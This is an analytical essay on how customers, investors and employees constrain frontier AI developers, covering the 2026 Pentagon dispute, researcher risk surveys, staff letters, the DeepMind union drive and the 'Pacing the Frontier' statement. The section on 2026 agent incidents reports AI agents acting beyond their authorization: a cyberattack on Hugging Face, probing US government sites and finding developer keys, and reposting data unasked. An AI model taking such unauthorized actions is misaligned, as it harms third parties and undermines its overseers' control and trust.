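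Like nuclear utilities, frontier developers are few, and a disaster at one would damage them all. But they compete much harder than the utilities do, insurers are retreating from the largest AI risks, and no federal agency oversees them as closely as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees reactors. The audits that Illinois now requires are a step toward keeping outsiders informed.

Even INPO is having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found that of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Many of these startups come from Silicon Valley. An industry consultant told Camacho that newcomers, who haven't seen the benefits of INPO, tend to regard it as more red tape.

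### What AI customers have rewarded

Many people switched chatbots in February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI made its own deal. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday, February 28, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before. US downloads of Claude rose 37% that Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when it became the top app in Apple's US store. On Monday, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

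However, the effect on OpenAI was small. That weekend ChatGPT had 2% fewer daily users in the United States than a week earlier, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* called the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business".

Claude kept much of what it gained. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026) reported each chatbot's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites. Claude's share was 0.92% in January, 2.91% in March and 2.66% in April. ChatGPT still had about 77%.

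The dispute probably caused most of the sudden jump in late February, but other factors also helped Claude. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market had already dropped from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Claude had also recently added a memory-import feature, which made it easier to switch. The web-traffic firm Similarweb warned that politics might not explain the whole surge, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026).

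*Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and market may be better aligned than critics had assumed. This is true of one part of the mission. Users rewarded Anthropic for refusing to help with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which gave it a political reputation. They learned nothing from the refusal about how well Anthropic tests its models or whether it would stop training a dangerous one. Anthropic also lost its largest government customer over the refusal, so a political reputation can attract some buyers and drive away others.

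This distinction affects the size of π. A company's premium discourages a safety shortcut only to the extent that customers would withdraw it if they learned of the shortcut. Someone who chose Claude because of the Pentagon dispute might not leave over a skipped safety test.

Businesses seem to care more about reliability, meaning whether a product works well when they need it. Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks purchases by more than 50,000 American businesses (VentureBeat, 2026). Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reported that 19.5% of these businesses paid for Anthropic's products in January, up from about 4% a year earlier, while 35.9% paid for OpenAI's. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic was ahead by April, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%.

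Anthropic's rise among businesses began well before the Pentagon dispute, so politics can't have started it. According to *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*, the threats to its lead that Ramp's economist saw were also practical. Claude was expensive, and Uber had already used up its 2026 AI budget on it. A shortage of computing power had also made the service worse.

Reliability and safety overlap. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's files fails at both. But a model can do what its user wants and still be dangerous, for instance if the user wants to build a weapon. A company with a reputation for reliability will work hard to prevent failures that hurt its customers, but it gains much less from preventing harm to other people.

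### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI startup. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's agents had also taken unauthorized actions on the internet during tests. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, and in another they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being asked. Neither case appeared to expose secret information, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

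Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Customers could have used small failures like these to tell which company was careful before anyone suffered a disaster.

There is little sign that customers punished either company. Fortune reported on September 1 that the Pentagon was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and to xAI's Grok, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public. Ramp's April figures came too early to show whether businesses reacted.

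Experts advised businesses to protect themselves. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) covered how to limit what agents can do on their own and how to recover from their mistakes. In October, security executives said in Alspach's *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (2026) that businesses could no longer assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards would meet their needs. A customer's own controls reduce its risk but do not make OpenAI or Anthropic more careful when they test a new model.

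Customers had reasons not to leave. The incidents did little damage, and many happened in tests unlike anything an ordinary business does with AI. Several other AI companies had disclosed similar problems, so a customer who switched might not have been any safer. Some customers may also have trusted the companies more for disclosing the incidents.

Investors didn't visibly punish Anthropic either. Two months after the September disclosures, it sold its shares for more than it had planned. Before the sale, Chakravorti wrote that investors were lining up despite the warnings in the prospectus, hoping for "eye-watering returns". The price might have been higher without the incidents, but any discount was too small to discourage the company much. OpenAI had no public share price that could fall.

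The incidents did more harm to the industry's shared reputation. Condon reported that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. After the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities feared a regulator that could close their plants. AI companies had less to fear from Washington. In the week of OpenAI's September disclosures, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

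## What AI researchers believe and how it affects hiring

Customers did little to punish AI companies for the agent incidents of 2026. Researchers could be stricter, because they understand the risks better and are hard to replace. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, quotes Demis Hassabis advising AI researchers to "vote with their feet" if they dislike what a company does, since they are in short supply. Belfield attributes researchers' early victories over their employers to this scarcity and to their shared culture.

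### What disapproval costs an employer

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, used a simple model of how morals affect pay. A worker accepts a job if

w − e − θm ≥ u

Here w is the wage, e is the cost of the effort, and u is the value of the worker's best alternative. m is how immoral the job seems, and θ is how much this worker minds that. A worker with a high θ wants more money or doesn't take the job.

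Whether the company has to pay more depends on how many people it needs. Suppose 100 researchers could do a job and each could earn $1 million elsewhere. Seventy don't mind the company's conduct, and the other 30 each want an extra $500,000 to work there. The company pays nothing extra if it needs 60 researchers, but if it needs 80, it must hire at least ten who object. Raising pay for all 80 to attract those ten would cost $40 million, while raising it only for the ten would cost $5 million.

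In Switzerland, jobs in industries that people consider immoral, such as tobacco and weapons, pay more. Schneider and colleagues compared ratings of each industry's morality with wages from 2010 to 2016. After controlling for other differences between workers, jobs and industries, they found that each standard deviation of perceived immorality went with 7% to 15% higher pay, depending on the industries and who rated them. But these jobs might have other drawbacks that explain the higher pay.

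They therefore also created labor markets in a laboratory. In the first experiment, 240 participants competed in groups of six for jobs advising a client, whose choices affected a donation for malaria treatment. In some groups, the job was to give harmless, honest advice. In the others, it was to recommend the one option that cut the donation, while stating that it would save the most children. The honest job paid around 3 Swiss francs per round, and the dishonest job paid about 2.6 francs more. People who had been honest in an earlier dice game applied for the dishonest job 62% of the time, compared with 91% for people who had lied to earn more.

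Honest participants may have avoided the job because fewer workers meant less harm. The second experiment, with 354 participants, removed this reason by having computer workers fill any vacancy. The job was to spread a false statement about gun violence and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. A human worker could pay 0.2 francs to make the transfer smaller, so someone who cared only about results should have taken the job and paid. Honest people still applied less often than the others, 79% of the time compared with 97%, and the job paid about half a franc more than a version that moved money in the opposite direction.

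Across both versions of the experiment, honest workers chose to pay to improve the outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the others. The people who would do the most good in a harmful job are therefore also more likely to avoid it, which is worrying for AI safety. The beneficial job paid about the same as a neutral one, so the experiment gave no evidence that a good cause lets an employer pay less.

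Scientists accept lower pay for some things they value. Better scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which can hide the trade-off. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist. Offers with more freedom to do science paid less, and those that allowed publishing paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. *The Price of Silence*, based on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that they differed widely in how much they wanted in return for giving up publishing. Some wanted nothing, while more able scientists and those who published to advance knowledge wanted more.

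Even a small pay premium would be expensive for a frontier developer. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would spend $7.5 billion a year, and a 7% premium would add $525 million. That is just enough to make the selfish $1.5 trillion company in the earlier example buy the $2 billion safety measure. However, skipping one measure probably wouldn't damage its reputation enough to cause a 7% premium, and even with that premium, a $10 billion measure would cost the company about $8 billion more than it was worth to it.

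### What researchers say about the risks

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who published at leading machine-learning conferences three times since 2016. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019 and published the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). All four surveys included a question about whether society should give AI safety research more priority than it had at the time.

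| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

In a 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A disaster caused by loss of control can't be more likely than one caused by AI in any way, so many respondents probably had no firm number in mind. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents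 gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

Roughly 80% or more of the researchers who received these surveys didn't answer. Those worried about AI might have been more likely to respond, though AI Impacts tried to prevent this in 2023 by saying little about the topic in its invitations.

Researchers object to some kinds of military work much more than others. In Zhang's survey, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed them working on military logistics. A Georgetown University survey of 160 American AI professionals, also from 2019, found that most were positive or neutral about working with the Defense Department. A company can therefore expect more opposition from its staff to weapons work than to military work in general.

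AI experts are also more hopeful than the public. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts, found mostly through conferences, and 5,410 American adults. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. A person can consistently expect great benefits from AI and also see a 5% chance of extinction.

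Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that experts disagree partly because some are unfamiliar with safety research. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas, though this may be because worried people read more about them.

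These surveys mostly describe the wider field, not the staff of frontier developers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides rare figures from inside one company. It found that 91% of Anthropic's responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of those staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

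Anthropic polled its own staff in August 2026, and 1,334 people from every department answered, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The company had more than 5,000 employees by November, so perhaps a quarter to a third of the staff took part. The survey also included 10,980 American adults from an opt-in online panel. Respondents estimated when AI could match a skilled professional at a task, whether or not companies used it for that. The survey covered AI's abilities and economic effects but not extinction. It therefore shows that Anthropic's staff expect powerful AI soon, but it doesn't show how dangerous they think it will be.

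In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, said that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake for civilization. These are the views of three people who chose to speak out, but Hubinger and Marks were criticizing an industry that still employed them.

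### How secrecy changed the field's norms

AI researchers have traditionally published their methods and often their code. As models became more capable, some researchers adopted habits from computer security, where people who find a dangerous flaw often keep the details private until someone has fixed it. In an early example of staged release, OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 first in 2019 and larger ones later. In Zhang's survey that year, 59% of respondents thought research institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it.

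Companies could cite these norms to justify publishing less, which also helped them keep their methods from competitors. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and most of its methods, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each reason mattered. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. A former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish can ruin a research career. If AI researchers resemble Stern's biologists, secrecy makes them more expensive to hire.

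Safety research has stayed more open, partly because a company gains little by keeping a rival's models unsafe. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behavior and published the results. Publishing such work also helps a company recruit safety researchers, who can build a public reputation without revealing how the company trains its best models. But companies still choose which results to release.

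### Mission against money

The best evidence that a safety reputation helps with hiring comes from data on how many staff companies keep and where those who leave go. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic was also growing fast and had a coding product that engineers liked, so its mission explains only part of its advantage.

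In 2017, the New York Times reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In the summer of 2025, Meta tested researchers' loyalty to their employers by offering far more. Sam Altman said in June that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and one researcher in his twenties accepted a package worth about $250 million over four years. Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI but few from Anthropic. Dario Amodei said that he had refused to match individual offers and that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down, some without even talking to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

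Anthropic employees' refusal of Meta's offers fits a belief in the company's mission, but staff at Thinking Machines Lab, a new company without an unusual safety mission, also turned down enormous offers from Meta. They may have liked their colleagues or expected their shares in the lab to rise sharply, though one of the lab's founders joined Meta a few months later. Anthropic's employees didn't necessarily lose money by staying, since the company's value rose about 25-fold between early 2025 and its listing.

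Anthropic's reputation among people who worry about AI is no longer secure. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If that view spreads, Anthropic could find it harder to hire the people its mission once attracted.

### Where worried researchers gather

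Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely over safety. Most of their early hires came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Each researcher worried about safety who joins Anthropic makes it more attractive to others with the same concern, and leaves fewer of them at rival companies to object.

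Whether this makes the industry safer depends on how many objectors it takes to restrain a company. Two companies with 500 researchers each might have 300 worried researchers between them. If these are spread evenly, they make up 30% of the researchers at each company. If 250 of them work at one company, worried researchers make up 50% there and 10% at the other. If objections from a quarter of a company's researchers are enough to stop a reckless plan, an even spread restrains both companies, while concentration restrains only one. If it takes 40%, concentration still restrains one company, but an even spread restrains neither.

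Having safety researchers together at one company can also help, because they work better with colleagues who understand the problem. Their discoveries may spread to other companies, but a careless company may not use them unless someone there insists.

The share of Anthropic's employees who are worried about AI is probably falling as the company grows. Former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture. The falling share could partly explain Marks's remark about senior staff, if the early employees who joined to work on safety now hold senior jobs. Senior staff may also be more worried because they know more.

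Worried staff don't always slow a company down, either. Marks said that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Researchers who accept this reasoning can still do work they believe may kill everyone, unlike the honest people in the experiments who refused harmful jobs.

### When AI does more of the research

Researchers' bargaining power depends on their company needing them, and AI is changing how many people companies need. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. A year later, AI agents directed by employees ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

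Junior researchers are losing bargaining power first. Their share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of the company's machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Anthropic sells the agents that do this work, and outside researchers questioned its motives for publishing the findings shortly before its listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). The company is still growing, however, and roughly tripled in size over the previous year.

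Senior researchers may have more power for now. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*). When one researcher directs work that used to need a large team, losing that person harms the company more. If Marks is right that senior staff worry most, this gives more power to the people most likely to object.

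But a company that needs fewer people can also be choosier about their views. The company in the earlier example had to pay extra because it needed 80 of the 100 available researchers. If agents cut that number to 60, it can fill every job with people who don't object. In 2023, OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave the company almost empty, but that kind of threat would be much weaker if a few dozen willing researchers and their agents could continue the work.

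Anthropic hasn't reached that point. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits how much its agents can accomplish. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. If the company decides that nobody needs to read it, employees will lose some of their bargaining power and some of their knowledge of what the company is doing.

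## Staff letters, petitions and unions

An AI company can usually find someone to replace a researcher who refuses a project or quits, but it can't easily replace hundreds of people who object together. Since 2018, employees of AI companies have organized letters, petitions and walkouts, and some are now trying to form unions. This pressure has changed which customers their employers serve, at least for a time, but has had much less effect on how fast the companies develop AI.

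### When a company gives way

Belfield gave two reasons for the early victories. AI researchers form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts who agree on how a problem works and what to do about it. They attend the same conferences and read the same papers, so they can reach a common position quickly, and managers and officials take it seriously. They also have bargaining power, which depends on how much each side would lose without an agreement. In 2020 a company couldn't easily replace its AI researchers or carry on "with just a skeleton crew", and bad publicity could cost the big technology companies customers. But few of these employees belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say in public even after they left.

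Belfield drew on the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished between objecting from inside an organization ("voice") and leaving it ("exit"). Managers listen to objections partly because they fear that staff will leave. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

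The bargaining part of this account fits into a short inequality. A company gives way to its staff when

q × L > C

A company will give way to a staff threat when doing so would lose it less than the threat's expected cost, which is the loss if staff carry out the threat multiplied by the chance that they will. Suppose 100 researchers threaten to leave over a contract, losing each one would cost $2 million, and managers see a 20% chance that all of them will go. The expected cost is $40 million, so the company will drop a contract that earns it $15 million but keep one that earns $200 million.

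Staff need a specific demand, because a threat works only if conceding would end it, and people who ask a company to be "more responsible" may never agree that it has complied. They also need to agree among themselves, which makes them more likely to act and makes losing them more damaging. The threatened action must hurt the company more than conceding would, so demands that are easier to meet succeed more often. Staff also have a better chance if no rival is ready to take the work. If one is, the company loses ground to it by conceding, and employees see less point in risking their jobs over a project that will go ahead anyway.

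### Project Maven

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. The number of signatures later reached roughly 4,000, according to Tom's Hardware, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles, which included its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion.

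The demand was specific, many staff agreed on it, and it was cheap to meet. Emails leaked to The Intercept showed that Google expected only $15 million a year from the work at first, though executives hoped for as much as $250 million a year later. If each resignation cost Google $2 million, the dozen that had already happened cost it more than the revenue it expected in the first year.

But a rival, the data-analysis company Palantir, took over the work, and Maven has since grown into a $13 billion program. Belfield described employees, managers and the government as three players who must all agree before AI companies do more military work. That is true within each company, but the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier, so Google's employees couldn't stop the project by stopping their own company from taking part.

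Google staff who had won one dispute soon faced another. In August 2018, they learned that the company was secretly building a censored search engine for China. Two employees who organized against it complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", in which individuals had to catch each bad project as it appeared. Google later dropped the search engine too. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end a rule requiring full-time staff to take such complaints to private arbitration instead of court.

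A general pledge could have spared employees from having to fight each contract separately, but Google's lasted less than seven years. When Google removed it in February 2025, the company had already won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web. Google had also made protest harder. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer who resigned over Maven says the company had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She adds that layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' bargaining power.

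### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic while negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on February 27. The total soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and eventually came close to a thousand. More than 100 Google AI employees also sent similar demands to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, according to The Decoder.

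The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter wanted to ensure that if one company refused the Pentagon's work, a rival wouldn't take it. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote of the Pentagon, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. If staff at every supplier had forced a refusal, the Pentagon would have had no one else to buy from. But the letter only showed each group of employees where the others stood. It didn't commit anyone to resign or strike, and it didn't cover xAI or the other companies that were willing to sell.

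OpenAI announced its own agreement the same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a clause that let the military use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It barred using them to direct autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said its agreement had better protections than Anthropic's earlier contract because the models would run only on cloud servers, behind safety filters that OpenAI controlled, with OpenAI engineers involved.

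Customers and staff objected, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On March 2, OpenAI published an amendment under which the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", including surveillance that relies on personal data bought from commercial brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

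The amendment addressed a gap, because American law lets the government buy such data and analyze it with AI, but its word "intentionally" leaves room for dispute. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* had doubted that the original protections would prevent mass surveillance, and The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that OpenAI's limits would hold. OpenAI was also losing customers that weekend, so the amendment can't be credited to employee pressure alone.

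Google's staff had less success when more than 600 of them wrote to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, on April 27, asking him to refuse classified military work. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed. The staff argued that Google couldn't see how the military used its AI on classified networks, so nobody could enforce limits there.

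Google confirmed a deal the next day, The Next Web reported. The contract allows the AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". Under its terms, the AI is not meant for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that if the government asks, Google must also remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. The protest letter grew to around a thousand signatures, while Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

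Such deals were worth up to $200 million each, a very small sum for Google. But after Anthropic's dispute, a company that refused could expect to lose far more than the contract. OpenAI and xAI had also agreed to similar terms, so Google's refusal wouldn't have kept AI out of classified work.

Objections at Google still seem to matter when the project is a specific weapon and the sum is small. Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon program for drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but internal records that Bloomberg reviewed showed the decision followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

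### The union drive at Google DeepMind

A week after the Pentagon deal, employees at DeepMind's London office began trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier developer. A DeepMind researcher quoted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said the aim was to make "the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that Google would drop them. The union is meant to raise q and L in the inequality.

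The employees want Google to restore its weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They also want it to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries. Only members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind could vote on seeking recognition, and 98% of votes were in favor. On May 19 Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

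Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by December the office was preparing to vote on union representation. If more people vote yes than no, the union will bargain for about 1,200 employees. Organizers hope over half the office will take part.

Winning recognition might not get the union what it wants. Google says employees can negotiate over pay, hours and holidays but not over which contracts it accepts. British law largely supports this, since compulsory recognition obliges an employer to bargain only over those three subjects. The union may have a better chance of winning a right to refuse certain work than a ban on military customers, because such a right is closer to an ordinary employment term. If Google refused to negotiate, the union would have to rely on publicity, resignations and the threat of a strike. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind research engineer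 who supported the union, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need constant maintenance, but she said DeepMind's staff were not close to striking.

The campaign has already helped win one small concession from Google, which has agreed to ease, for new hires, a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that forbids staff from ever disparaging the company, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported. Steinhorn writes that Google is looking at changing existing contracts too. Liguori, who made the clause public, resigned in October over Google's military contracts, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. In a 2024 letter, "A Right to Warn", current and former employees of several AI companies had asked for an end to such clauses.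 The demand was specific and Google gave up almost nothing by agreeing to it, while refusing it looked bad.

Unions are making slow progress elsewhere. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. In the United States, only 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some staff at Anthropic had become interested in organizing, partly because they worry about the concentration of corporate power. This account is secondhand, and the same employee thought Anthropic's staff were unusually loyal to Dario Amodei.

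### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, about a week after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society may need to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

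The signatories asked the government, rather than their employers, for the means to arrange a slowdown later, not for an immediate one. By contrast, more than 1,000 Amazon employees wrote to their own chief executive in November 2025 to warn that the company's AI plans would damage democracy, jobs and the planet. They withheld their names (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*).

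The first 1,134 people to sign "Pacing the Frontier" included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026). About three-quarters of the signers gave their names, including Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. By August 2 there were 1,324 signers, including Ilya Sutskever, who now has his own AI company (Willison, 2026).

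The signatories were still a small minority of staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff signed. The estimate is rough because it relied on LinkedIn for the size of each company. Mowshowitz thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people, which would explain why the signatories included so many important people despite their small number.

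Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and admired its careful wording, which let people sign regardless of whether they wanted to slow down now or how likely they thought AI was to kill everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the wording hid too much. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He said its engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could help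 create dramatically better commutes.

People who disagreed about slowing AI development signed the carefully worded text. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed any attempt to stop development.

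The staff had asked Washington to help the companies coordinate, but in September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to do it themselves. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they told frontier developers that coordinated efforts to pace AI were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. President Trump ruled out slowing down that same month. Companies have set their own conditions for slowing down, but those depend heavily on what their rivals do.

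### Why contracts are easier to change than speed

The cost of conceding explains much of the difference between Maven and a slowdown. The table uses the earlier assumption that each departure costs a company $2 million, and treats all lost revenue as lost profit. The last row uses the example of Anthropic losing a fifth of its revenue during a six-month delay.

| Demand | Cost of conceding | Departures needed to outweigh it |
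|---|---|---|
| Drop Maven at its initial size | $15 million | 8 |
| Refuse a Pentagon deal, with no retaliation | $200 million | 100 |
| Refuse a Pentagon deal, with $2 billion of retaliation | $2 billion | 1,000 |
| Delay a frontier model by six months | $6.7 billion | 3,350 |

The last figure is about three-fifths of Anthropic's staff. The real number would be smaller if leading researchers left, or if so many people left at once that work stopped. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, but they did so to make the board reinstate the chief executive it had dismissed.

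A slowdown would also cost employees money. Losing a $200 million contract would not noticeably affect the share price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. But if a long delay cut the share price by 10%, an employee with $5 million of stock would lose $500,000.

Staff also find it harder to agree on speed than on weapons work. Most AI researchers in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, and an employee can see whether the company has signed a contract. There is no equally clear sign that a company is moving too fast. People who want a slowdown have to settle how long it should last, which models it should cover and what would end it. They also have to answer the objection that a less careful company would use the time to catch up.

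Even on military work, employee pressure has had modest results since 2018. Google's employees ended one contract and won a pledge that the company later withdrew. OpenAI's employees may have helped to tighten one clause.

### When executives sign too

"Pacing the Frontier" was unusual for a staff letter because executives signed it and companies praised it. This may be because executives and staff share the same fear. Several founders had worried about AI for years before they had products to protect, and some signatories' personal comments were much more alarming than the statement. If no company can safely slow down alone, it also makes sense to ask the government for help. An OpenAI employee liked the statement because it asked for something AI companies couldn't do on their own.

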